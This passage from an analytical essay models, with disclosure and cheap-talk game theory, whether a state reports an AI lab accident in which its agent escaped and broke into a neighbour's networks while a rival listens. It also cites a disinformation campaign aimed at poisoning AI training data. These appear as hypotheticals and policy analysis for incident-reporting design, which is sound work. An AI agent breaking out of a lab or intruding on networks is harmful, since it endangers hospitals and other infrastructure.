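| Exposure cost rises to 10 or more | 0.3 to 1 | 91% |

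Orland's choice depends only on the ratio of C to a, so halving the exposure cost has the same effect as doubling the gain from warning. Once C reaches 10, Orland does not report even the worst accident. A modest change in C can therefore make a large difference to Tessia.

A notification agreement helps only if it covers the middle of the scale. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the planned channel to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. If Orland and Tessia agreed to report only accidents above 0.6, that would change nothing, since Orland reports those anyway.

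There is some evidence that real states respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked how many countries reported meningitis cases to WHO. Vaccination requirements for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, began in 1988, and reporting fell afterwards, especially among countries that had reported relatively few cases between 1966 and 1979. One would expect these countries to stop first, since they presumably had the least to gain from help. After a scheme to provide vaccine began in 1996, reporting rose among countries that had not previously reported outbreaks. The study compares periods without an experimental control, so something else may have changed at the same time. Still, in the same set of countries, reporting fell when it became more harmful to the reporting country and rose when it became more beneficial.

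The costs of disclosure can be large. Malani and Laxminarayan describe how Peru's South American neighbours banned its food immediately after it reported cholera in 1991. Peru lost 790 million dollars in food sales and tourism, far more than the disease cost it in health and productivity. The damage came from the neighbours Peru had warned, which were protecting themselves, rather than from a rival exploiting a secret.

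For AI incidents, C corresponds to a company's fear of giving away its technology. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reports for AI agents, warns that worry about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. It contrasts this with the European Union's aviation rules, under which authorities must remove identifying details from reports and must not be punitive toward the people who file them. These protections lower C for a pilot or an airline among many, but they would do less for Orland if only a few countries had agents capable of the break-in. A notice that gives instructions but leaves out the cause also lowers C.

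### Outside detection

So far, nobody discovers what Orland hides unless Varn looks for it. Now suppose that a hidden accident has a one-in-four chance of leaking without a search. The effect depends on who learns of it.

| Who learns of a hidden accident, one time in four | What Orland gets by silence | Hidden range | Protection Tessia loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 27% |
| Only Varn | −1.5 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 11% |
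| Varn and Tessia | 2.5s − 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 20% |
| Only Tessia | 2.5s | 0.3 to 0.8 | 41% |

If Varn has a spy in the laboratory, silence protects Orland less, so Orland has less reason to hide the accident from Tessia. The same holds if Tessia also finds out, but too late to protect itself. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) describe the equivalent among firms, where some managers disclose what they know to pre-empt a leak.

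If both countries hear in time, detection gives Orland a quarter of the gain from reporting and a quarter of the loss. Its choice therefore stays the same, but Tessia learns of some accidents that Orland chooses to hide.

In the last row, surprisingly, Tessia is worse off because its own engineers sometimes find the intruder without Varn hearing of it. Orland can then count on part of its gain without reporting, so it stops reporting accidents between 0.6 and 0.8. Tessia loses more from the missing reports than it gains from its engineers' discoveries, and it comes out ahead only if they find about 70 per cent or more of hidden accidents. This assumes that Orland knows how good the engineers are, so Tessia has a reason not to advertise their skill.

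Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, also find that an outside source can crowd out disclosure, but for another reason. In their model, a manager may or may not know the firm's value, and investors see a news item that may be accurate or worthless. If the news is very good and the manager says nothing, investors conclude that the news is probably false, since a manager who knew of such a high value would have disclosed it. They also become more likely to think that the manager doesn't know the value, which makes it safer for a manager who does know to stay silent. The manager therefore discloses less than without the news, though investors may still know more overall. In Orland's case, Varn would dismiss a rumour of an accident of 0.8 if no report followed, because Orland reports accidents that serious, but it could not dismiss a rumour of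 0.5 in that way.

Malani and Laxminarayan argue in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011) that better tests may not lead to more disclosure, because with better tests, a country that reports truthfully loses more trade. They find that informal surveillance, such as following rumours, is less likely to discourage reporting. It can also correct a false alarm, as they explain in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009).

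Outsiders have already uncovered at least one AI incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed criteria on ten cases, including the Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that spread disinformation to get it into AI training data. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors identified the operation without using data from the AI systems themselves. But Pravda was a deliberate campaign on public websites, and an escape from a closed laboratory may leave far less for journalists to find.

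### How a state differs from a firm

| | Wagenhofer's firm | Orland |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from disclosing | A higher price from investors | Real protection for Tessia, which also benefits Orland |
| Minor cases | Low-value firms hide | Orland reports minor accidents |
| Cover for silence | Low-value firms that also hide | Months without an accident |
| Equilibria with the example numbers | Three | One |
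| If everyone knows there is something to disclose | Anything from 0 to 87% of firms hide | Orland reports everything |

The difference in minor cases comes from the first row. A firm worth 0.3 discloses nothing because investors who see the figure will pay only 0.3. Tessia's opinion of Orland doesn't enter the model. When Orland reports a small break-in, Tessia cleans a few machines, and Orland benefits even if Tessia thinks poorly of Orland's laboratory.

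This also explains why Orland's model has a single equilibrium. If Varn probed more often, Orland would hide less, and Varn would then have less reason to probe, which pushes both sides back towards the same point from wherever they start. By contrast, when investors think well of silent firms, more firms keep quiet, including valuable ones, and this justifies the investors' good opinion. To predict Orland's behaviour, one needs to know the costs and the accident rate, but not which of several conventions about silence people follow.

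The contrast over minor accidents depends on reports being free, though. Suijs showed how much a fixed disclosure cost changes the outcome for firms, and such a cost matters here too. If each report cost Orland 1 in staff time and embarrassment, it would hide accidents below 0.1 and also those from 0.3 to 0.7. It would then be silent over the same two ranges as the firms, but the lower range would consist of accidents too minor to be worth reporting.

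Firms also face penalties for concealment. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, cite Honda, which the American road-safety regulator fined 70 million dollars in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury over 11 years. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to make firms disclose information, particularly when it would help competitors. If Varn had its one-in-four chance of finding out and Orland also incurred a penalty of 6 on being caught, Orland would hide nothing. But no regulator can fine a state as the American one fined Honda. A penalty would have to come from other governments, which may have their own reasons to overlook the concealment.

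### How much depends on the assumptions

Full reporting at q = 1 depends on a probe by Varn doing as much damage after silence as after a report. That is doubtful, because the report names the flaw. Suppose a probe after silence does only 1 unit of damage to Orland. At q = 1, Orland then hides accidents from 0.3 to 0.5, even though Varn knows there has been an accident and probes every time. Orland would report everything only if the damage from a probe after silence were at least 3, the gap between C and a·K. Malani and Laxminarayan's condition depends on the same difference, between what a country suffers after a report and what it suffers from suspicion alone.

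Orland may also lie. If Tessia's response depended on the reported severity, Orland could describe an accident of 0.5 as one of 0.29. It would gain 2.9 and lose nothing to Varn, a better result than it would get from silence or the truth. It would do this for every accident from 0.3 to 0.89. Varn would soon notice how many accidents Orland reported at 0.29, and would start to attack after those reports too. Orland can't misstate hard evidence this way, but a severity estimate doesn't really count as hard evidence. Einhorn (2010) studied firms that can both withhold a figure and bias it, and found that the two decisions affect each other.

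There may be more than one sender. If a private company runs the laboratory, Tessia hears of an accident only if the company tells the government and the government passes it on. If the company hides accidents from 0.4 to 0.7 and the government hides those from 0.3 to 0.6, Tessia hears of nothing between 0.3 and 0.7. Alternatively, the company and the government may each be able to warn Tessia directly. Kartik and colleagues analyse senders who each hold separate evidence on the same question. Each sender expects the others' evidence to move the listener towards the truth anyway, so it has less to gain from either disclosing or hiding its own. They find that an extra sender therefore makes the others disclose less when disclosure harms the sender, and more when concealment does. If exposure is the main harm, Tessia should not assume that two possible sources will make it better informed than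 one.

The model also covers only one month, but Orland and Tessia will still be neighbours next year, so Tessia can reward openness over time. Even a sender that gains nothing itself from warning might then report. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), which models firms that share news of cyberattacks, finds that no firm discloses anything if the game is played only once. Suppose that Tessia has a one-in-four chance of eventually discovering, too late to protect itself, that Orland hid an accident, and would then stop sending warnings worth 12 to Orland. Orland's expected loss from hiding the accident is 3, which is just enough to make it report everything.

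But Varn also learns over time. Suppose it thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. One reported accident, however small, raises the probability it assigns to 0.5 to five in six, because reports are five times as frequent if the laboratory is that accident-prone. Varn is then more suspicious of later silences. Orland might therefore hide a trivial accident that it would report if it considered only the current month.

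The most important assumption is how the exposure cost changes with severity. In the model, the cost jumps to 6 at a severity of 0.3 and stays there, so Orland reports its worst accidents. If the cost kept growing, at 12 per unit of severity, Orland would lose more than it gained by reporting at every severity from 0.3 up, and would hide even its worst accidents. A flat cost is plausible if any report above 0.3 lets Varn steal the same AI model from the same laboratory, but less plausible if more severe accidents reveal more advanced capabilities.

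A minor accident can also reveal a major capability. Suppose Orland's agent breaks a kind of encryption that everyone thought secure, but only gets into a single printer in a Tessian library and does nothing there. The severity is perhaps 0.1, so Orland gains 1 by reporting the accident. But Varn would learn from the report that Orland may be able to read Varn's diplomatic cables. If Orland loses 6 as a result, it stays silent. In the original model, it would have reported any accident this small.

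Now suppose that exposure is independent of severity. Seven accidents in ten still reveal something worth exploiting. Orland reports the three in ten that reveal nothing exploitable, and it reports the others only if their severity is above 0.6.

| | Exposure rises with severity | Exposure unrelated to severity |
|---|---|---|
| What Orland hides | Accidents from 0.3 to 0.6 | Revealing accidents below 0.6 |
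| Share of accidents hidden | 30% | 42% |
| Protection Tessia loses | 27% | 25% |
| Share hidden if the gain from warning doubles | 0% | 21% |

Orland hides more accidents, though on average they are less severe and Tessia loses slightly less. The larger change is in the last row, where the condition for full reporting no longer works. However much Orland gains from warning Tessia, some revealing accidents will be too small for that gain to outweigh the loss from disclosing them. An outsider can no longer treat a small accident that Orland hides as evidence of carelessness, since it may have been the year's most revealing accident.

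Economists have begun to build such models for firms. In Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu's *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), only the manager knows what disclosure would cost, and the cost need not depend on the firm's value. Verrecchia's fixed cost is a special case, and so is Dye's uninformed firm, because having nothing to disclose is like facing an infinite cost. They find that when disclosure costs are low, greater uncertainty about them makes disclosure less likely. They fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied a good deal. Their model also allows for the many forecasts of bad news, which older fixed-cost models rule out.

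## Warnings that cannot be checked: how a second listener changes credibility

So far, Orland has had hard evidence and only had to decide whether to show it, but on that Wednesday afternoon it would have little. It can name the flaw in the remote-access software, and Tessia's engineers can soon confirm that the flaw exists. They cannot confirm that the agent is off, that it entered only two networks, or that the accident is bad enough to justify taking hospitals offline tonight. Tessia has to act on these claims or ignore them before anyone can check them, so they are cheap talk. Whether Tessia should believe them depends on what Orland would gain by making different claims.

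### Two listeners, one statement

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the sender knows which of two situations is true. Suppose everyone knows that the laboratory had an accident, but only Orland, the sender, knows whether it was grave or minor. Tessia chooses whether to disconnect its hospitals, and Varn chooses whether to probe the laboratory. Each would act if it knew the accident was grave and do nothing if it knew it was minor. The model leaves out reputation and side payments, so Orland cares only about what the listeners do next.

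Orland's payoff is the sum of one number that depends on Tessia's action and one that depends on Varn's.

| | Grave accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Tessia disconnects | v1 | 0 |
| Tessia carries on | 0 | v2 |
| Varn probes | w1 | 0 |
| Varn leaves the laboratory alone | 0 | w2 |

The zeros are harmless because only the difference in Orland's payoff between a listener's two actions affects what Orland says. For example, v1 is how much better off Orland is after a grave accident if Tessia disconnects than if it carries on. Since a probe hurts Orland, w1 is negative and equals minus the exposure cost.

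Suppose Orland speaks to Tessia alone, and Tessia believes whatever it hears. After a grave accident, Orland gets v1 by telling the truth and 0 by lying. After a minor one, it gets v2 or 0. Tessia's trust is justified only if Orland has no reason to lie in either situation:

v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0

The same goes for Varn alone, with w1 and w2. A public statement moves both listeners at once, so the truth brings Orland v1 + w1 or v2 + w2, and a lie brings it nothing from either. A public statement is therefore credible if

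v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0

If all four numbers are at least zero, both sums are too, so a sender that would be honest with each listener alone will also be honest with both together. The reverse does not hold, because a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one.

Even when these conditions make honesty possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the listeners ignore everything Orland says and Orland has no reason to say anything meaningful.

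### The five cases

Farrell and Gibbons sort the possibilities into five cases. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Sums | Private claim to Tessia | Private claim to Varn | Public claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 5, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 3 | Credible | Credible | Credible |
| One-sided discipline | 5, 2 | −3, 1 | 2, 3 | Credible | Not credible | Credible |
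| Subversion | 5, 2 | −6, 1 | −1, 3 | Credible | Not credible | Not credible |
| Mutual discipline | 5, −1 | −3, 2 | 2, 1 | Not credible | Not credible | Credible |
| No communication | 5, −1 | −6, 2 | −1, 1 | Not credible | Not credible | Not credible |

Full communication has no rival in it. Varn would have to be a second neighbour whose precautions Orland welcomes.

In one-sided discipline, a probe lowers Orland's payoff by 3. If Orland spoke to Varn alone, it would call every accident minor, and Varn would learn nothing. In public, calling a grave accident minor would avoid the probe but leave Tessia's hospitals connected, which would lower Orland's payoff by 5. Orland therefore tells the truth, and both listeners can rely on it. Varn, the rival, benefits from Tessia's presence because it learns something Orland would not have told it in private.

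In subversion, a probe lowers Orland's payoff by 6. Orland would get 5 − 6 = −1 by publicly admitting to a grave accident and 0 by calling it minor. Both listeners can work this out, so they learn nothing from a public statement. A private warning to Tessia would still be credible, as long as it did not leak. One of Farrell and Gibbons's examples is treaty negotiations, which might contain nothing but posturing if every statement were public.

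When the rival is also listening, Tessia learns nothing from Orland's reassurances. Orland would say "the incident was minor and is under control" after a minor accident or a grave one, so the statement is uninformative even when it is true. Tessia would still have good reason to believe an announcement of a grave accident, because making it after a minor one would leave Orland 3 worse off, but Orland won't make that announcement. With hard evidence, by contrast, Orland stayed silent about some accidents because of the harm from exposure, but its reports of the others remained believable.

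Tessia also needs to know how much Orland fears Varn. Suppose that one accident in five is grave, and that Tessia thinks Orland's loss from a probe is equally likely to be 3 or 6. Out of 100 accidents, Orland truthfully calls 10 grave and calls the other 90 minor, though 10 of those are also grave. Its reassurances are false one time in nine, and Tessia has to decide whether that is reliable enough for a hospital.

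Farrell and Gibbons consider only equilibria in which nobody acts at random. Goltsman and Pavlov point out in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (2008) that random behaviour can let some information through where the five cases allow none. In the subversion case, suppose Varn probes one time in six after hearing that an accident was minor. Orland then loses 1 on average whether it admits a grave accident or calls it minor, so it is willing to admit the accident was grave some of the time. Varn's occasional probes after silence work the same way in the hard-evidence model. In the subversion case, this requires Tessia to be less easily alarmed than Varn, which seems unlikely for a country with hospitals at risk.

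In mutual discipline, v2 is −1 because Orland would like Tessia's hospitals offline even after a minor accident. The precaution makes Orland feel safer, and Tessia bears the burden. If Orland spoke only to Tessia, it would raise the alarm every time, and Tessia would stop listening. If it spoke only to Varn, it would play down every accident. In public, the two temptations check each other. A false alarm would gain Orland 1 from Tessia's extra caution but lose it 2 by attracting Varn, so Tessia is better informed when Varn is also listening. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a politician who flatters liberals and conservatives separately but may have to tell the truth when both are in the room.

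The last row differs from the mutual discipline case only in the cost of a probe. When that cost is 6, Orland calls every accident minor in public, and nobody believes anything it says in any setting.

### When the sender would rather say nothing

Honest talk can be possible but unattractive to the sender. Suppose everyone thinks that one accident in four is grave. Tessia has patients at risk and will disconnect if the chance that an accident is grave is at least 10 per cent. Varn will probe only if that chance is at least 40 per cent. If Orland says nothing useful, the chance stays at 25 per cent, so Tessia disconnects and Varn does not probe, which is the best outcome for Orland after a grave accident.

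Farrell and Gibbons call such a game incoherent, since on their existing beliefs one listener would act as if the accident were grave and the other as if it were minor. A listener acts as if the accident were grave when it puts the chance of that above a threshold of x2/(x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 are its gains from choosing correctly after a grave accident and a minor one. Tessia's gains are 9 and 1, so its threshold is 10 per cent. Varn's are 3 and 2, so its threshold is 40 per cent. The game is incoherent whenever the prior chance of a grave accident is between 10 and 40 per cent.

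| | After a grave accident | After a minor accident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline, Orland honest in public | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| One-sided discipline, Orland reveals nothing | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mutual discipline, Orland honest in public | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Mutual discipline, Orland reveals nothing | 5 | 2 | 2.75 |

With the numbers for one-sided discipline, Orland would choose honesty if it had to settle on a policy before any accident. After a grave accident, it would wish it had chosen silence. But it can't simply switch to silence, because if it normally spoke up after minor accidents, Varn would infer from its silence that this one was grave.

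With the numbers for mutual discipline, Orland prefers to reveal nothing, whatever has happened. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with one promotion to offer and two candidates, each of whom will stay at the firm as long as she has a fair chance of getting it. The boss wants to keep both, so tells neither who will get it. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that such a sender may refuse to make public statements, which people could believe, but happily make private ones, which are bound to be meaningless. A neighbour who gets a private briefing but no public statement might therefore ask whether Orland would have said the same thing after any accident.

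If Tessia's threshold were 30 per cent, neither listener would act without a statement, and the problem would disappear. Orland could always keep both from acting by calling the accident minor, so an honest equilibrium cannot leave it worse off than if neither acted, and after a grave accident it gets 2 instead of 0. Farrell and Gibbons expect honest talk in such cases. Even if the listeners expected the message to mean nothing, the sender could explain that it would have no reason to raise a false alarm, and they could not fault the argument.

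### More than two degrees of severity

In Goltsman and Pavlov's model, the situation, which can stand for severity here, can be any number between 0 and 1. Each listener chooses how strongly to respond. The sender wants both responses to match the severity, but each listener prefers a response that is higher or lower by a fixed amount, its bias. In their main examples, all severities are equally likely, and losses grow with the square of the gap between the actual and preferred responses.

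The sender can say nothing credible in private to a listener whose bias is above 1/4. If the bias is smaller, the sender can credibly say which of several ranges the severity falls in, and it can offer more ranges as the bias shrinks. When it speaks publicly to both listeners, it behaves as if it were talking to one listener whose bias is the average of theirs.

Suppose Orland warns two neighbours, a nervous one with a bias of 0.3 and a complacent one with a bias of −0.3. Neither would believe a private warning. In a public warning their biases average to zero, so Orland can credibly give the exact severity. If Orland truthfully reports an accident of severity 0.5, the neighbours respond at 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If Orland said 0.4 to calm the nervous neighbour, they would respond at 0.7 and 0.1, and the loss would rise to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

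The model fits two neighbours better than a neighbour and a rival. It assumes that the sender wants everyone to respond more strongly to a worse accident, but Orland wants Varn to do nothing, however severe the accident.

It also shows that a credible public statement may be worth less to the sender than a private one. If one listener has no bias and the other has a bias between 0.25 and 0.5, a public statement informs both roughly, while a private conversation informs the first exactly and the second not at all. The sender does better with the public statement up to a bias of about 0.29, and with the private conversation above that.

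Combining public and private messages can work better than using either alone. For listeners with biases of 0 and 0.25, Goltsman and Pavlov have the sender announce publicly whether the severity is above 0.73. If it is, the sender privately tells the unbiased listener the exact figure. If it isn't, the sender says nothing more to anyone. The sender's average loss is 0.129, against 0.135 with the best public statement and 0.146 with the best private conversations. The other listener overreacts, which tempts the sender to understate the severity. The silence after a mild announcement makes understating less attractive, because the sender loses a private conversation with a listener who wants the same thing.

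When both biases are 0.25, neither public nor private talk by itself conveys anything, but a neutral mediator can help. The sender reports the severity in secret to the mediator, who recommends the strongest response whenever the reported severity is above five-sixths, and at random one time in ten when it is lower. Understating the severity no longer guarantees a mild response, so the sender has less reason to do it. But a warning agency that raised false alarms on purpose would probably soon lose the hospitals' cooperation.

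In both of these models, if the sender can credibly tell each listener something in private, it can also credibly tell them something in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean 2008), a master's thesis, shows that this no longer holds once there are three possible situations. In an invented example, the agent may have entered Tessia's network through a software flaw, a stolen password or a listening device that Orland's own spies had planted. Tessia would respectively patch the software, change its passwords or remove the device. Varn would respectively exploit the flaw, do nothing or keep itself busy searching its own networks for similar devices. Orland gets the amounts below when a listener's response fits the true route, and 0 when it doesn't.

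| True route | From Tessia | From Varn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Stolen password | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Listening device | −4 | 1 | −3 |

In private, Orland can credibly tell Tessia whether the agent used the flaw. If it did not, Tessia assumes a stolen password, and Orland need not mention the device. Orland can also credibly tell Varn whether there was a device, and if there was none, Varn assumes a password. In public, Orland would deny the flaw, because it loses 1 by admitting it, and deny the device, because it loses 3 by admitting that, so neither denial is credible. Orland can't even credibly say whether the route was a stolen password. If it said "not a password", Tessia would look for a device, so after an accident that involved one, Orland would claim that the route was a password.

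McLean calls this mutual subversion. It arises when Orland wants to hide one thing from its neighbour and another from its rival, which is quite plausible for a state with an intelligence service.

### A firm that is believed because its competitor is listening

Accounting research has also modeled mutual discipline. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Gigler, 1994) studies a firm that needs money from investors, faces a competitor, and makes statements nobody can verify. Raghunandan's slides, *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler '94)* (2015), set out the model. The firm knows how large demand for its product will be. It wants investors to think demand is high, so that they will accept a smaller share of the firm for their money, and it wants the competitor to think demand is low, so that the competitor will produce less. Neither would believe what the firm told them privately.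 If the firm makes a public statement instead, it can credibly say which range demand falls in, but never the exact figure.

This holds only if the firm raises neither too little money nor too much. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 14, the price is demand minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If the firm needs about 5.3 from investors, it can credibly say whether demand is above or below 12.

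| Public statement | Competitor produces | Share of the firm that investors get |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is below 12 | 3.67 | 39% |
| Demand is above 12 | 4.33 | 28% |

A firm facing demand of exactly 12 does equally well with either statement. With higher demand, it prefers to say "above" because its profits are larger and keeping a bigger share of them matters more. With lower demand, it prefers "below". If the firm needed less money than about 4.7, the competitor would matter most to it and it would always understate demand, and if it needed more than about 6.1, it would always overstate demand. The range between these amounts is narrow in this example, and the firm's credibility depends on outsiders knowing how much money it needs.

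The competitor's presence helps this firm because the firm is tempted to exaggerate to investors. A second listener would help Orland in the same way only if Orland is tempted to exaggerate to Tessia. If Orland simply benefits when Tessia is safe, Tessia can already believe a private warning, and a second listener can't make it more credible.

### What people did in the laboratory

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov tested all five cases on 48 Princeton students in four sessions of 12. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to the sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails" and was free to lie. Each receiver chose between two actions without seeing the coin. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which both receivers got the same message. The computer formed new groups and assigned new roles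 every round. Students earned 4 US cents per point and took home between $24.80 and $33.20, including $10 for turning up.

When the sender and receiver had the same interests, senders told the truth at least 96 per cent of the time and receivers believed them 97 per cent of the time. When the sender always wanted the receiver to guess wrong, theory predicts that half the messages will be true, by chance. In the two games of this kind, 72 and 63 per cent of messages were true, and receivers believed the message 56 and 57 per cent of the time.

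Each group of three played a combination of two of these games. The table gives the sender's payoffs in Farrell and Gibbons's notation. Theory predicts 100 per cent in every column for the first three rows and 50 per cent for the last two.

| Case | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Messages true | First receiver believed | Second receiver believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 10 | 25, 25 | 100% | 98% | 97% |
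| One-sided discipline | 25, 25 | −15, −15 | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | −10, 20 | 20, −10 | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 10, 10 | −15, −15 | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | −15, −15 | −20, −20 | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Senders responded to the second receiver much as Farrell and Gibbons predict. The clearest case is mutual discipline, where, with the same payoffs, 43 and 63 per cent of senders' messages were true in the two private games and 94 per cent were true in the public game. Across ten comparisons between a private game and the public game that contained it, the predicted change in behaviour, or lack of change, occurred every time for senders and eight times for receivers.

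The receivers departed furthest from the theory. In one-sided discipline, messages were nearly always true, but second receivers believed only 17 per cent of them, so most chose the wrong action. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the first receiver. That can't be the whole explanation, since receivers with the same conflict believed 56 per cent of private messages. Many second receivers seem to have taken the message for a lie and done the opposite. A rival that reasoned this way would gain less from a public warning than the theory predicts.

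The subversion result matters more for accidents. Adding a hostile listener reduced the share of true messages from 97 to 80 per cent, but it reduced the share of first receivers who believed the message from 97 to 22 per cent. Most of these receivers, who stand in Tessia's place, disbelieved a true message. In the theory, the neighbour loses because the sender stops telling the truth, but in the laboratory it lost more from its own disbelief. The experiment matches Orland's case only loosely, because its sender wanted the second receiver to be wrong about everything, while Orland is happy for Varn to know that a minor accident was minor.

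Some of the excess honesty came from participants who were systematically truthful as senders and trusting as receivers, according to the published version, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2014). Mistakes in the groups of three became rarer over the 20 rounds and fell fastest in the games that people found hardest. But the students saw the true result after every round, whereas governments seldom have a serious accident to learn from and may never find out whether a reassurance was true.

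Other experiments suggest caution about the strength of these effects. Drugov and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, also found that public talk disciplines senders, but much more weakly than the theory predicts. *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, by Li and Peeters, gave a sender a reason to understate the size of a market to two firms deciding whether to enter it. The firms learned true information from the messages, but their entry decisions were no more efficient than they could have been without any messages.

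## What a rival does with the report

In the worked model, Orland's exposure cost was a single number, 6. The sources of that loss matter because Orland can reduce only some of them. Varn may learn of an ability it did not know Orland had, find a weakness to attack, or gain knowledge to copy. The agent's skill at finding unknown flaws is an ability, and the update server is a weakness. If the report described the tools and instructions the laboratory gave the agent, Varn could copy them. The flaw in the remote-access software is also a weakness, but Orland shares it with everyone who uses that software, probably including Varn's ministries.

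Some of these parts may be gains. Suppose that Orland would lose 5 from an attack on the laboratory and 3 from the copying, but gain 2 because Varn is so impressed by the agent that it drops a competing project. The total loss is 6, as before. If Orland disconnects the update server before Varn reads the report, the 5 disappears and the total falls to 1. Orland gains at least 3 by reporting any accident that Varn would exploit, so it would report everything. Disconnecting the server doesn't prevent the copying, because Varn can't unlearn what it has read.

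### An ability the rival did not know of

In *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, Jansen (2005) studies two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. One may have found a cheaper method, which it can prove to its competitor or keep secret. As with Darrough's firms that compete on quantity, proof of lower costs leads the competitor to cut output, which helps the innovator. But the proof also lets the competitor achieve a share, κ (kappa), of the same cost saving, which makes it want to produce more.

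Suppose the price is 13 minus the two firms' total output. The competitor's unit cost is 4. The innovator has the new method with a probability of 40 per cent, and its unit cost is 1 with the method and 4 without it. The table gives the competitor's output, which an innovator with the method wants to be as low as possible.

| Share copied (κ) | After disclosure | After silence, if innovators normally disclose | After silence, if innovators normally conceal | What the innovator does |
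|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | Discloses |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | Either |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | Conceals |

When the competitor can copy only a fifth of the saving, disclosure discourages it more than any silence would. When it can copy three-fifths, disclosure makes it a stronger competitor than it would have been in ignorance. In the middle row, the right choice depends on what the competitor takes silence to mean. In general, disclosure pays if

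κ < ½(1 − b)

where b is the probability that the competitor, having heard nothing, gives to the innovator having the method. If p is that probability before anyone speaks, disclosure is the only equilibrium when κ is below (1 − p)/2, and concealment is the only one when κ is above ½. Between these values there are three equilibria, and in one of them the innovator discloses some of the time.

Companies seem to use announcements this way. Jansen mentions the claim that Microsoft announced products early to drive competitors out of its markets. The question came up in the American licensing case against the company in 1994–95, but the judge did not restrict its announcements.

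Jansen's competitor backs off when it learns that it faces a strong opponent. A state might race harder instead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are developing a powerful technology, such as an advanced AI system, which could cause a disaster for both. Each has a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race, k, is its capability minus its safety. The better performer is more likely to win:

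P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is high when luck matters little. At m = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, and at m = 6 a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time. The winner then uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability that this goes well. If it does, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is the enmity between them. If it goes badly, both get 0.

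How much safety each state chooses depends on what it knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a setting in which neither state knows any capability, even its own, with one in which each knows only its own and one in which both capabilities are public. Consider the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with η at 0.9 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.44. States that know neither capability choose a safety level of 0.8. A state that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1.9. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for three pairs of states.

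| Capabilities | Neither state knows anything | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.3 | 20% | 26% | 89% |
| 1.4 and 0.4 | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 20% | 74% | 89% |

A state that knows it is only 0.1 behind in capability can overtake by being slightly less careful. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.11, where overtaking is no longer worth the risk for the state behind. A state that is 1.0 behind can't catch up even if it abandons safety, so the leader can be as careful as possible. When each state knows only its own capability, a strong state takes care because it is probably ahead, and a weak one takes more risk.

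Emery-Xu and colleagues find that across all possible pairs, with the same enmity and range of capabilities, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development and rises as the remaining steps become clear. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their work on nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons.

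Their historical cases are less persuasive than the model. They contrast Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of October 1957, with Soviet boasts about missiles. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The boasts were unproven, so American planners had to guess. Believing they were far behind, they built over 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, though they already led by 40 to 4 in 1961. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that proof of a real Soviet lead might have prevented the build-up. But the Americans raced even though they thought the gap was large, which could equally mean that states do not give up when they are behind. The paper also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap makes a race more dangerous if enmity is high.

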